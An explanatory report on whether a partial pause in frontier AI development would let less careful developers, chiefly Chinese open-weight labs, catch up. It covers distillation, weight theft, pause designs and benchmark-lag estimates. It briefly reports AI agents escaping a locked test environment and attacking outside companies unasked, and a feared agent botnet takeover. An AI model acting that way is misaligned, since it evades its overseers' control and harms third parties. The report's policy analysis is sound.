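# Would a Partial Pause in AI Development Let Less Careful Developers Catch Up?

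## What a partial pause is and how others could catch up during one

A partial pause in AI development is a halt or slowdown that binds some capable developers or countries and leaves others free to continue. Since 2023, people have proposed stopping or slowing the development of more powerful AI, mostly to give safety research time to catch up. Few of these proposals could bind every capable developer, so most would be partial in practice. The common worry is that developers who continue will close the gap with those who stopped, and may be less careful.

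Whether less careful developers catch up during a partial pause depends on how AI capability passes from one developer to another, which depends on how developers make and release their models.

Developers make a large AI model by *training* it. A program processes enormous amounts of text and other data and adjusts billions of numbers inside the model until it predicts the data well. Developers then train the model further to follow instructions, write software or work through long problems. The final numbers are the *model weights*. Anyone who has them can run the model, and copying them costs almost nothing compared with producing them.

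*Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Training the largest models takes very large numbers of specialised chips running for weeks or months. *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028*, by Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, ranks compute as the most important ingredient of a leading model. *Algorithmic progress*, meaning better methods or data, also matters because it lets a developer reach the same capability with less compute, so poorer companies can later afford a level that only the richest could reach at first.

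A developer can keep a model for internal use, sell access to it as a service, or publish its weights. Customers of a service send questions and get answers, while the weights stay on the developer's machines. An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify, and the developer cannot recall those copies. The *frontier* is the highest level of capability reached so far, by publicly released models unless stated otherwise. A *leader* is a developer or country at the frontier that is considering a pause, and a *follower* is a developer or country that is behind the frontier and not bound by the pause. A follower's *lag* is how many months after the leader it reaches a given capability.

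### Four routes by which followers advance

Followers can keep advancing on their own while the leader pauses. They can train stronger models by finding better methods and by buying or renting more chips, neither of which requires the leader's cooperation.

They can also build on open-weight releases. A follower that downloads a strong model can train it further, study its design, or use it to write code and generate training data. Developers with little compute gain the most, because someone else has already paid for the expensive initial training. Chinese companies are major publishers of such models. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (July 2026) reports that American labs and policymakers worry that China's open-weight models are closing the gap and putting advanced capabilities beyond anyone's control.

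*Distillation* means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. The follower sends a great many questions to the leader's public service, collects the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This gives it a large supply of worked examples that would otherwise take expensive experts or long trial and error to produce. The follower never sees the leader's weights and needs only access to the service, which it can get through ordinary customer accounts.

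The last route is theft and leaks. An intruder or disloyal employee who copies a model's weights gives the recipient its whole capability at once. Someone who steals research secrets, or remembers them after changing jobs, gives the recipient a shortcut that still takes compute to use. Avi Parrack of Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, thinks these transfers could matter more than any research race. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can distil American models or steal weights and algorithmic secrets, since China could then close much of the gap overnight.

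A follower can make two kinds of progress through these routes. *Own progress* is what it would still make if it could take nothing more from the leader. *Borrowed progress* depends on the leader's outputs, ideas, staff or stolen secrets. The same route can produce both. A follower's in-house research, for example, is borrowed progress to the extent that it relies on papers the leader published. Progress from using the leader's open-weight models is also borrowed, but progress from using another follower's is not, because those models would have appeared whether or not the leader was working.

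The effect of a pause depends on how much of a follower's progress is borrowed from the leader and how much is its own work. If the leader stops completely, a follower eight months behind that only borrows can match the leader's last model but can't go beyond it. If the follower instead relies entirely on its own work and moves at the leader's old speed, it draws level after eight months and then pulls ahead. Real followers fall somewhere between these cases, and much of the disagreement about pauses is about where.

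### The objection in four steps

People often argue against a partial pause in a single sentence about China. The argument is easier to test when split into its premises, each of which needs different evidence.

1. **While the leader pauses, followers keep advancing.** To test this, one has to measure the present lag, then estimate how fast followers move with their own compute and ideas and how much they gain through distillation, theft, leaks and departing staff.
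2. **Followers therefore reach the dangerous level of capability before the leader, or sooner relative to the leader than they otherwise would.** Calculating the gap at the end of the pause tests this, and past cases in which developers held back provide a check on the calculation.
3. **Followers are less careful.** The evidence here is what followers publish, what safeguards their models carry (the training, filters and access rules meant to prevent misuse or misbehaviour), and how those safeguards hold up.
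4. **So total risk rises.** This is the conclusion, and testing it means weighing the harm of a smaller lead against the good that the extra time does, after allowing for any measures that slow the followers as well.

The "dangerous level" is the point at which a badly built or badly guarded model could do catastrophic damage. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave an example in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). He worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misbehaving AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Other writers would set the level elsewhere, and the choice matters because a follower can be close behind on one ability and far behind on another.

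The second premise is about the leader's head start over a follower. A pause shortens that head start, which is the time the leader would have had to study dangerous capabilities and prepare defences before a less careful developer had them too. The pause does not by itself make the follower reach those capabilities any earlier, and may well delay it, since there is less new work to borrow. The follower would get there earlier only if it gained something from the pause, such as the leader's customers, investors or staff.

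Even if the first three premises hold, the conclusion does not automatically follow. Without a pause, the leader might have hurried and carelessly built a dangerous model. A pause that prevents this removes one risk but increases another, so the two have to be compared.

Many people who want a slowdown accept much of the objection. Axios described the situation as a prisoner's dilemma in which everyone may be safer if all slow down together, but whoever slows alone risks defeat. Garekar (2026) reported in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that President Trump rejects a slowdown because he regards AI leadership as a contest with China. Amodei wants a slowdown but accepts the same logic. Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, quotes passages in which Amodei writes that American companies should slow down only as far as their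 lead over authoritarian states allows, and warns that projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party would pull ahead if they slowed further.

He fears that outcome for two reasons. The first is the danger of an accident, because the Chinese projects "will run the alignment risks that US companies are carefully preventing" (alignment is the work of making a model pursue what its developers intend). The second is that even if the projects avoid those risks, China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. Only the first danger depends on carelessness, since a careful rival could still build the drones.

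Critics have challenged both halves of the argument. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but finds the rest of the argument "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks which capability the lead is supposed to be in, how large it must be and how long it would last, and he points out that drones also need minerals, factories and trained engineers. Shultz objects that Amodei offers no evidence that people in China are unconcerned about alignment, and disputes that American companies are preventing the risks at all. This objection has some merit, because "less careful" is a comparison and the leaders' own record is poor in places. In July 2026 OpenAI, the American developer of the GPT models, disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal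 Labs. The premise may still be true, but supporting it requires evidence about both sides.

### Kinds of pause

A partial pause can cover one company, all of one country's companies, or a coalition of countries. When a single company stops, every other developer can gain on it, including domestic rivals whose models are nearly as good. Anthropic has made this point about itself. Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *We Must Pace the Frontier*, reports the company's view that a pause by one lab "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that is missing. When all of one country's companies stop, only foreign developers can catch up. In the current debate, this nearly always means American companies stopping while Chinese ones continue. A pause by a coalition of countries leaves even fewer developers who could catch up, and if the coalition included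 both the United States and China, few developers with comparable compute would remain outside it. The main worry would then be cheating by members, which is why people planning such agreements put so much effort into verification.

Pauses also differ in what they stop. A halt to *training* rules out new large runs, usually above some threshold of compute, while researchers keep experimenting and customers keep using existing models. A halt to *research* also stops the search for better methods. A halt to *release* keeps a finished model from the public, though the company may still use it internally. *Pacing* means slowing the growth of capabilities without stopping it. Parrack defines it by inputs, as a developer deliberately running its research below maximum speed, for example under a cap on research compute, while continuing to deploy AI. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures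 Project, a group that forecasts AI development, instead defines it by results, as moderating when models above a specified capability appear in a given jurisdiction.

The choice of what to stop can matter more than the length of the stop. Anthropic delayed training its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 to improve its alignment work and the security around its weights. It also adopted, as an experiment, a 14-day wait after training each model before using that model for research on future ones. Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the training delay of about six weeks, with research still running, postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, though he thinks this figure is slightly too low. He estimates that the 14-day wait, if kept up as AI takes over more of the research,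 would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. These figures come from a forecasting model with very wide uncertainty, but the reason for the difference is clear. During the training delay, researchers can keep using the best available models, while the waiting period stops them from using each new one.

The same choices determine which ways of catching up remain open to followers. In the table below, the first three rows differ in who stops, and the other four differ in what stops.

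| Kind of pause | Followers' own progress | Open-weight releases | Distillation | Theft and leaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One company stops | Open | Open | Open, including rivals' newer models | Open |
| One country's companies stop | Open abroad | Open: existing weights, plus whatever followers publish | Open while foreign users keep access | Open |
| A coalition stops | Open only outside the coalition | Existing weights stay available; members can agree to publish no new ones | Open for models still on offer | Open, and members may spy on one another |
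| Training stops, public access continues | Open | Open for weights already published | Open, but the models on offer stop improving | Open for existing weights and for new research findings |
| Research and training stop, public access continues | Open | Open for weights already published | Open, but the models on offer stop improving | Open for existing weights and methods; no new ones appear |
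| Release stops, training continues | Open | Closed for the withheld model | Closed for the withheld model, open for older ones | Open, with a more valuable target |
| Pace slows, deployment continues | Open | Open | Open, and the models on offer improve more slowly | Open |

None of these pauses stops outsiders' own progress or prevents theft. That takes separate measures, such as chip export controls and better security, which a government can adopt with or without a pause.

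The design of the pause matters most for distillation, in which followers train on the answers of a leader's model. If the leader halts training but keeps selling access, followers can go on learning from its best public model until they have extracted what they can. If it withholds a new model instead, outsiders have no answers from that model to train on. But the withheld model is more capable than anything on the market, which gives thieves more reason to steal its weights from the company's servers. A leader that withholds its models without improving its security may therefore limit gradual copying but increase the risk that someone steals a whole model at once.

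### From the 2023 letter to pacing

The best-known early proposal is *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter published on 22 March by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, and signed by more than 31,000 people. The signatories asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Other AI development could continue. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors", with governments imposing a moratorium if the labs could not arrange one quickly. During the pause, labs and outside experts were to write shared safety protocols, which independent auditors would check.

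As written, the letter called for a pause by every developer that mattered, and the pause would have been partial only if one of them refused. People still objected at once that others would catch up. Nine days later, the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) replied that nobody "wins" by building a powerful system that no one can control, and that six months is too short for others to catch up.

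The reply about winning does not answer the objection, which is that a careless follower might build such a system anyway. The reply about time depends on how far behind the followers are, and the staff gave no figure for that lag. It also goes out of date quickly. Parrack puts the American research lead over China at a few months in October 2026, so a six-month halt that the followers ignored could now last longer than the lead.

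Amodei thinks that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because developers would have had nothing useful to do with the time. Models then could not act coherently as agents or carry out serious deception or cyberattacks. He writes that trying to learn about alignment from them was like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models do misbehave in ways worth studying, and he believes that spending an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical capability could greatly reduce the risk.

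Two developments changed his mind about pace. AI progress had sped up sharply since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI was doing more of the work of building the next AI, a process called *recursive self-improvement*. And in the Hugging Face break-in, he had seen a swarm of agents attack targets that nobody had asked them to attack. Others in the industry took a similar view. By July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition urging the US government to back an international framework for slowing AI development.

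His September essay sets out three steps. First, each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, so that others can verify that it keeps its promises. Anthropic committed to this on its own. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law is an obstacle. Third, democratic governments seek coordination with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance. The catch-up objection applies almost entirely to the second step, because outside evaluators need not slow anyone down much and a working global agreement would leave few followers free to catch up.

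On 30 November he turned the plan into principles for legislation. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, names five:

- **Risk assessment.** Companies assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or begin using one internally, and they disclose serious incidents.
- **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or organisations they license, test frontier models, and the government can block a release or an internal training run that poses an unacceptable risk.
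- **Embedded evaluators.** The access that Anthropic granted voluntarily becomes a duty for every frontier company.
- **A speed limit on recursive self-improvement.** A significantly more capable model has to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before its developer may use it to improve future models.
- **Pacing the frontier.** The law moderates the rate at which capabilities advance across the whole industry.

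The speed limit and the industry-wide pacing would be a partial pause in the sense used here, because they would bind American companies but nobody in China. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, quotes Amodei on how he would address this. He would combine domestic rules with export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, blocks on remote access to data centres, stronger protection for weights and algorithmic secrets, and a crackdown on distillation. These measures address every route to catching up except open-weight releases. Chip controls and access blocks slow the followers' own progress, security addresses theft, and the crackdown addresses distillation.

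Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, its benefits are great, and he believes developers can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. A week later, he said he would support a verifiable, global pause that included China, according to Betz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (2026) adds that he doubts such an agreement would last and prefers broader measures to slow development worldwide.

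Amodei's plan may not provide the year or two he wants, because he limits any slowdown by democracies to the size of their lead. If the lead is a few months, the rest of the time has to come from holding China back or from an agreement with it. He also concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field", which suggests that followers borrow progress from the leader and would slow somewhat if the leader did. Parrack thinks the plan can work because he measures the lead in compute. He estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, an advantage of years, so it could slow its research a good deal and still keep pace.

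Lifland takes nearly the opposite view. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far more than any lead could cover. He would therefore pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and use the time to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed set on racing regardless, American developers would resume, as slowly as they could without losing. The partial pause would last as long as the talks, and the danger from followers would depend on whether the talks ended before the lead ran out.

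## Measuring how far the followers are behind

Estimates of the followers' lag published since October 2025 range from under two months to about ten. Most of this spread comes from differences in method. Researchers who agree on every model's test scores can still report different lags if they choose different tests, compare different groups of developers, or use different start and end dates to measure the lag.

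### How researchers turn scores into months

Researchers compare models on *benchmarks*, fixed sets of tasks on which every model is scored. The most direct way to measure the lag is to set thresholds on a benchmark, usually every five percentage points. The lag at each threshold is the time from when a *closed* model, one whose developer does not release the weights, first passes it to when an open-weight model first does.

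For example, OpenAI released o1-preview, its first model that reasons at length before answering, on 12 September 2024. It was the first model to pass some of the thresholds. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its open-weight model R1 on 20 January 2025, and R1 passed several of the same thresholds. The lag on those thresholds was 130 days, or about 4.3 months. One release can pass several thresholds at once, so the researcher counts each pair of models only once per benchmark. The researcher also discards a threshold if some major model that never took the test would probably have passed it first.

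Closed models have passed some thresholds that no open model has reached, so the full length of those lags is not yet known. These unfinished lags can distort a chart of the lag over time. If the researcher plots each lag by the date a closed model passed the threshold, the most recent dates will include only the gaps that closed quickly, and the followers will seem to be speeding up. Plotting each lag by the date an open model reached the threshold avoids this problem.

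Other researchers first merge many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, does this with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch estimates every benchmark's difficulty and every model's capability together, choosing the values that best predict the models' actual scores. This puts models tested on different benchmarks on the same scale, where OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150. On a chart of scores against dates, the best closed models and the best open ones form two lines that rise in steps. The horizontal distance between the lines is the lag in months, and the vertical distance is the gap in points.

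The measured lag also depends on which date counts as the follower's release. Willison (2026) reported in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the Chinese company Moonshot began selling access to that model on 23 October and promised the weights by 4 November. Raschka (2026) found in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the model matched Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released on 1 September. The lag is therefore 52 days if measured to the date customers could first use the model, and 64 days if measured to the promised date for the weights. By 3 December no stronger open model had appeared, and Raschka put the lag at 93 days. The lag grows each day until the follower's next release, so measuring it on release day gives the lowest figure in the cycle.

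### Estimates for open-weight models

In October 2025, Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the frontier by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The gap in scores was about 7 points. The time lag varied widely. Open models took about 14 months to match GPT-4, but in the summer of 2024 Meta's Llama 3.1-405B was on a par with the best closed model.

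Epoch AI repeated the measurement in May 2026 with a different method. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, its researchers took the best open model available and looked back for the last date on which the frontier model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months. The average gap was 8 points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11.

Both of these estimates count a statistical tie as catching up. In the May version, the researchers resampled the benchmark scores many times and recalculated the index each time. If the open model scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations, they counted it as tied. When they required a strictly higher score instead, the estimated lag rose from four months to six.

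The choice of tests affects the measured lag as much as the tie rule does. By the stopwatch method, the lag in a 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks was 4–6 months on the nine public ones, whose questions anyone can read, and 8–10 months on the eight private ones, whose questions the operators try to keep secret.

In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, written for the research firm SemiAnalysis in August 2026, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues argue against using one set of benchmarks for all years, because once developers master a benchmark, it no longer separates good models from better ones. They divided the years since 2022 into three eras, chose separate tests for each, and measured how long open models took to match the era's first leading closed model. The lag was 8.5 months for reasoning models. For agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools, it was 4.8 months measured against Anthropic's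 Claude Opus 4.5 and 6 months measured against OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

The 8.5-month lag can be compared directly with the lag in the stopwatch example, because both are measured from o1-preview. It is twice as long because Cloutier and colleagues used different tests. On those tests, R1 scored 12 points below OpenAI's model, and DeepSeek did not close the gap until its May 2025 update.

The most recent figure is Raschka's, which put Kimi K3.1 Pro about three months behind in December 2026. It uses the Progress Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, and counts only closed models that the public could use. By the same measure, Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

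Estimates of how far a single release lags can differ widely between scales, as they did for an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K3 of July 2026. Raschka put it 95 days behind when its weights came out. scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, calculated a lag of 1.2 to 1.6 months on Artificial Analysis's better-known Intelligence Index and 4.4 to 5.3 months on ECI. The pseudonymous author attributes the difference to how each scale is built. Agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of the Intelligence Index, which doesn't account for how hard each benchmark is. ECI does account for difficulty, and it includes difficult mathematics, where Kimi K3 was weak. On this view, the Intelligence Index is a good measure of everyday usefulness but not of general capability.

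### Estimates for China and the United States

Comparing open models with closed ones is different from comparing China with the United States, though people often treat the two as the same because the strongest open-weight models are now Chinese. Amazon and Meta have published weights too, and Chinese companies keep some models closed, such as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. Which comparison matters depends on who pauses and what people fear. If all American companies pause, including those that publish weights, the followers are Chinese developers of both open and closed models. If people fear that anyone could download a dangerous model, the nationality of its developer makes little difference.

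Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. That is twice its October 2025 average for open-weight models, which is shorter partly because Meta published some of the strongest open models of those years. When the 17-benchmark comparison includes only Chinese open models, the lag is notably larger before July 2024, when Meta released Llama 3.1, and almost unchanged afterwards.

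The US government has its own estimate. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model, in April 2026, and CAISI (2026) concluded that it was about eight months behind the American frontier. The method treats models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. Each model *i* has a capability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

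pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ),

where σ is the logistic function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time. The evaluators fitted these values to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, giving equal weight to cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

On the resulting scale, each additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a given task. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800, so GPT-5.5's odds were about twelve times as high. DeepSeek's model performed much like GPT-5, which OpenAI had released in August 2025. In DeepSeek's own published results, its model matched ones that were only about two months old.

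CAISI's estimate of eight months and Epoch AI's estimate of four, published in the same month, conflict less than they seem to. On ECI, too, DeepSeek V4 Pro scores just below GPT-5, with 149.2. But Epoch AI scores Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, another Chinese open-weight model from that April, at 151.0. The frontier barely moved between August and early November 2025, so fewer than two extra points put Kimi K2.6 ahead of three months' worth of closed models. The tie rule lowered Epoch's average further.

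| Estimate | Groups compared | Tests | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Open and closed | ECI, since January 2023 | 3.5 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open and closed | ECI, January to May 2026 | 4, or 6 without ties |
| 17-benchmark analysis, 2026 | Open and closed | Public; private | 4–6; 8–10 |
| Cloutier and colleagues, August 2026 | Open and closed | Agent tasks | 4.8–6 |
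| Raschka, December 2026 | Open and closed | Progress Index | 3 |
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | China and United States | ECI | 7 |
| CAISI, May 2026 | China and United States | 16 benchmarks, some unpublished | 8 |
| scaling01, July 2026 | China and United States | Intelligence Index; ECI | 1.2–1.6; 4.4–5.3 |

Lags in particular skills can be longer than the general lag. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly and six to seven months in cybersecurity.

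### Looking back and looking ahead

The estimates in the table are of *backward-looking* gaps, which measure how long ago the frontier reached the follower's current level. A *forward-looking* gap is the time the follower still needs to reach the frontier's current level.

The forward-looking gap is the one that matters for a pause, because it is how long the leader could stop, starting today, before losing its lead. It equals the backward-looking gap only if the follower covers the remaining distance as fast as the leader did. If the leader has recently sped up, it covered that distance quickly, so the backward-looking gap is short, but a follower still moving at the older pace will need longer.

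Researchers can measure a backward-looking gap as soon as the follower's model is out, but a forward-looking gap requires a forecast. In July 2026 scaling01 made one for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had launched on 7 April. The model has no official ECI score, so scaling01 estimated it at 161 and extended the trend lines of Chinese models to see when they would reach that score. The line for Chinese models as a group reached 161 in March 2027, 11 months after the launch. The steeper lines for Moonshot and Z.ai, another Chinese developer, reached it in late December 2026, a little under nine months after the launch. These gaps are about twice the backward-looking gap for China at the same time.

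They also overstate how long a pause could have lasted, because they start from April. More than three months had passed by mid-July, when Kimi K3 came out. If an American pause had begun then, a Chinese model would have reached the level of Mythos Preview between five and eight months later.

Later events suggest that even this forecast was generous, at least on one index. Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June, scores about as high on ECI as Mythos Preview was estimated to. By the time Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out on 4 November, less than five months later, that model had passed Fable 5 on Raschka's index. The result does not refute the forecast, which used a different scale, but it suggests that a single release can quickly overtake a trend line.

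Forecasts have also failed in the other direction. In *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, Dborin used the gap on the Intelligence Index to predict that an open model would be at the frontier on that date, but Raschka measured a lag of 93 days that day.

### Why eight points can mean seven months or four

A gap in points looks like a convenient basis for a forecast, since one can divide it by a speed. Epoch AI estimates that the ECI frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, the 8-point gap of early 2026 is worth

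8 ÷ 14 × 12 ≈ 6.9 months.

Yet Epoch measured a lag of four months for the same models over the same period.

The tie rule explains most of the difference. The 8 points are the full gap between the two best scores, while the four-month lag is measured by counting an open model as level with a closed one that scores somewhat higher. Without the tie rule the lag is six months, which leaves less than one month of the difference unexplained.

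The rest comes from the frontier's uneven pace, which means a gap in points doesn't convert to a fixed number of months. On 24 April 2026 the best open model, Kimi K2.6, scored 151.0 and the frontier was at 161.7. At 14 points a year, that gap of 10.7 points equals about nine months. But the frontier had first passed 151 only five months earlier, with Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025. It had climbed from 150.3 in early October to 161.7 in late April, a pace of about 21 points a year. Starting in October inflates that figure because the month came at the end of a flat stretch, but counting from August still gives between 16 and 17. The pace has changed even more over a longer period. Epoch AI found that the best score grew almost twice as fast in the latest two years it examined as in the two before.

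If the leader pauses, the time a follower needs to catch up is the gap divided by the follower's speed. scaling01 estimates that Moonshot gains 13.8 ECI points a year and Z.ai 16.2, so they would close an 8-point gap in about seven and six months respectively. The seven-month figure is therefore a reasonable first guess at how long the followers would have needed to reach the early-2026 frontier, though it is a poor description of how old their capabilities were at the time. It assumes that they would keep up their pace while the leader stood still, which depends on how much of their progress is their own.

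### Errors that shrink or stretch the measured lag

The best-documented error makes followers look closer than they are. A developer can raise its score on a public benchmark by training on very similar tasks, or by failing to remove the questions from its training data, without making the model equally good at other tasks. Private questions are much harder to prepare for, which is the most likely reason the lag nearly doubles on private benchmarks. CAISI saw the same pattern with DeepSeek V4 Pro, which scored 90% on GPQA-Diamond, a public science test, against 96% for GPT-5.5. On an unpublished test of translating software between programming languages, it scored 44% against 78%. The evaluators had committed to their benchmarks before seeing any results, so they could not have picked ones where DeepSeek did badly.

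Developers can also choose which results to publish. Moonshot reported results on 35 benchmarks for Kimi K3, and the model beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released a week earlier, on 19 of them. As scaling01 points out, 24 of the 35 tested vision or agent tasks, and none covered cybersecurity, biology or serious mathematics. When Epoch AI tested Kimi K3 on FrontierMath, a set of hard and mostly secret mathematics problems, it scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, a seven-month-old model.

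The followers' progress is real. In *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, Lambert (2026) presumes that the leading Chinese developers focus slightly more on benchmarks than the leading American ones, because they want to be seen as close behind the best closed models. But he thinks attributing their standing to overfitting alone would be "incredibly naive and incorrect". Open models are far behind on a few unusual tests and unexpectedly strong on many others. He finds them less robust in use, for instance with very long inputs. Cloutier and colleagues similarly prefer Claude Fable 5 for their own daily work, even though Kimi K3 scores higher on their agent tests.

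Poor hosting, by contrast, makes followers look further behind than they are. Operators of private benchmarks do not want to send secret questions to a developer that might keep them, so they often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies that promise to store nothing. These companies sometimes introduce subtle faults that lower the scores. This could explain part of the difference between private and public benchmarks, but probably not all of it. CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro itself on cloud chips with the developer's recommended settings, checked the set-up by reproducing one of DeepSeek's published results, and still estimated a lag of eight months.

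Secret questions sometimes leak to the leaders as well. OpenAI had access to FrontierMath problems, and the operators of the ARC-AGI reasoning tests expose their questions to some extent whenever they test a closed model through its developer's service. If this raised the closed models' scores, those models passed thresholds earlier than they otherwise would have, and the measured lag on these tests is too long.

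Missing test results can make the lag look larger or smaller than it is. In October 2025, Epoch AI had too few results to score several recent open-weight models, and warned that the gap probably looked larger than it was. By May 2026, its main concern was that the gap could look too small, because leading companies do not always release their best models. Unreleased models have no public scores, so the measured frontier is below the real one.

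Mythos Preview gives an idea of the size of this effect. Anthropic's employees could use a version of it from 24 February 2026, 15 weeks before the public could use Fable 5, which has about the same score. Followers also hold models back before release, but scaling01 suspects that they test for safety less thoroughly, and that this might add a month to the true gap. Cloutier and colleagues reply that such delays are nothing new, as OpenAI took 218 days to release GPT-4 after it finished training. That is a good reason not to attribute any recent change in the lag to such delays, but it does not shorten the lag between the developers' best internal models.

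On balance, the errors probably make followers look closer than they are, and the estimates from secret questions deserve the most weight. Those estimates suggest a backward-looking gap of roughly eight months in general capability in the spring of 2026. The shorter lags on agent tasks still matter, because much of the feared misuse would consist of such tasks.

### Whether the gap is closing

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the gap between open and closed models as "widening slightly" between October 2025 and May 2026, but the evidence for this is thin. The increase from 3.5 months to four is well within the uncertainty of the earlier figure, and the two figures come from different procedures and cover periods of very different lengths. "Steady" better describes the gap on ECI up to May.

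The 17-benchmark analysis gives stronger evidence that the lag is growing. The lag was smallest around the release of DeepSeek R1 in January 2025 and has grown since. It grew on both the public and private benchmarks, which share no tests, so a quirk of one benchmark is unlikely to be the cause.

The gap has been closing on agent tasks and coding. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that catch-up time halves with every era, but this overstates their result. A fall from 8.5 months to 4.8 is close to half, but for the closed model that scored higher on their tests, the time fell only to 6 months, a drop of less than a third. The pattern also rests on only three eras. The trend lines that scaling01 drew show Chinese models overtaking American ones on the Intelligence Index in late 2027, but the lines for ECI never cross.

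Epoch's average stops in May, before Moonshot's recent releases. When Kimi K3 was released in July, it was only about 5 ECI points below the public frontier, compared with an average gap of 8 earlier in the year. On Raschka's index, the lag on release day was 71 days for Llama 3.1-405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. The last three figures suggest that the lag has narrowed since early 2025, but four releases, measured largely on public tests, are weak evidence of a trend.

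Cloutier and colleagues think the gap moves in cycles, which would explain these conflicting results. A leading company finds a new way to make models useful, such as long reasoning or reliable agents, and jumps ahead. Others work out how it did so and close the gap, until the next jump. Lambert likewise observes that the focus of benchmarking shifts every 12 to 18 months, and expects open models to struggle as leaders move into specialised work such as law, accounting and healthcare. If this is right, a narrowing gap in one cycle is weak evidence about the gap in the next, as long as the leaders keep working. During a pause, though, the leaders would not make the jumps that have reopened the gap each time, and the followers could go on closing it.

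## Checking what open-weight releases spread and how careful the followers are

The catch-up objection depends partly on how fast dangerous abilities spread and how well the followers guard them. A follower that guarded a dangerous ability as well as the leader does would add much less risk. A lag in general capability does not measure either factor. Researchers have published more measurements of open-weight models for cyberattack than for any other dangerous ability.

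### What a release of weights makes permanent

A company that sells access to a closed model can still act against misuse after release. It can monitor customers, screen requests and answers with separate programs, ban accounts, repair a safeguard that someone has broken, or withdraw the model. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, warns in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that a developer permanently loses these options when it publishes the weights. Anyone can then run a copy that nobody monitors and pass it on.

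The main remaining safeguard is training the model to decline harmful requests. This training comes with the weights, but people who hold the weights can often reverse it easily. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) therefore treats its test results for that model's refusals as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse it.

Recipients can also make an open-weight model more capable by training it further. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026, two months after GLM-5.2, and attributed every gain to further training of the same base model, as quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026). Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* likewise describes K3.1 Pro as a further-trained version of Kimi K3. Both companies were improving their own models, but another developer with enough chips and data could do the same with the published weights. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, which allows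 almost any use.

Not everyone who downloads a large model can run it. Chris McGuire, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, said in an interview in *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (Froman, 2026) that Kimi K3 is too large for an ordinary laptop or desktop and needs specialised AI chips, usually rented in the cloud. Cloud companies may therefore have some chance of noticing abuse, but only on machines they operate.

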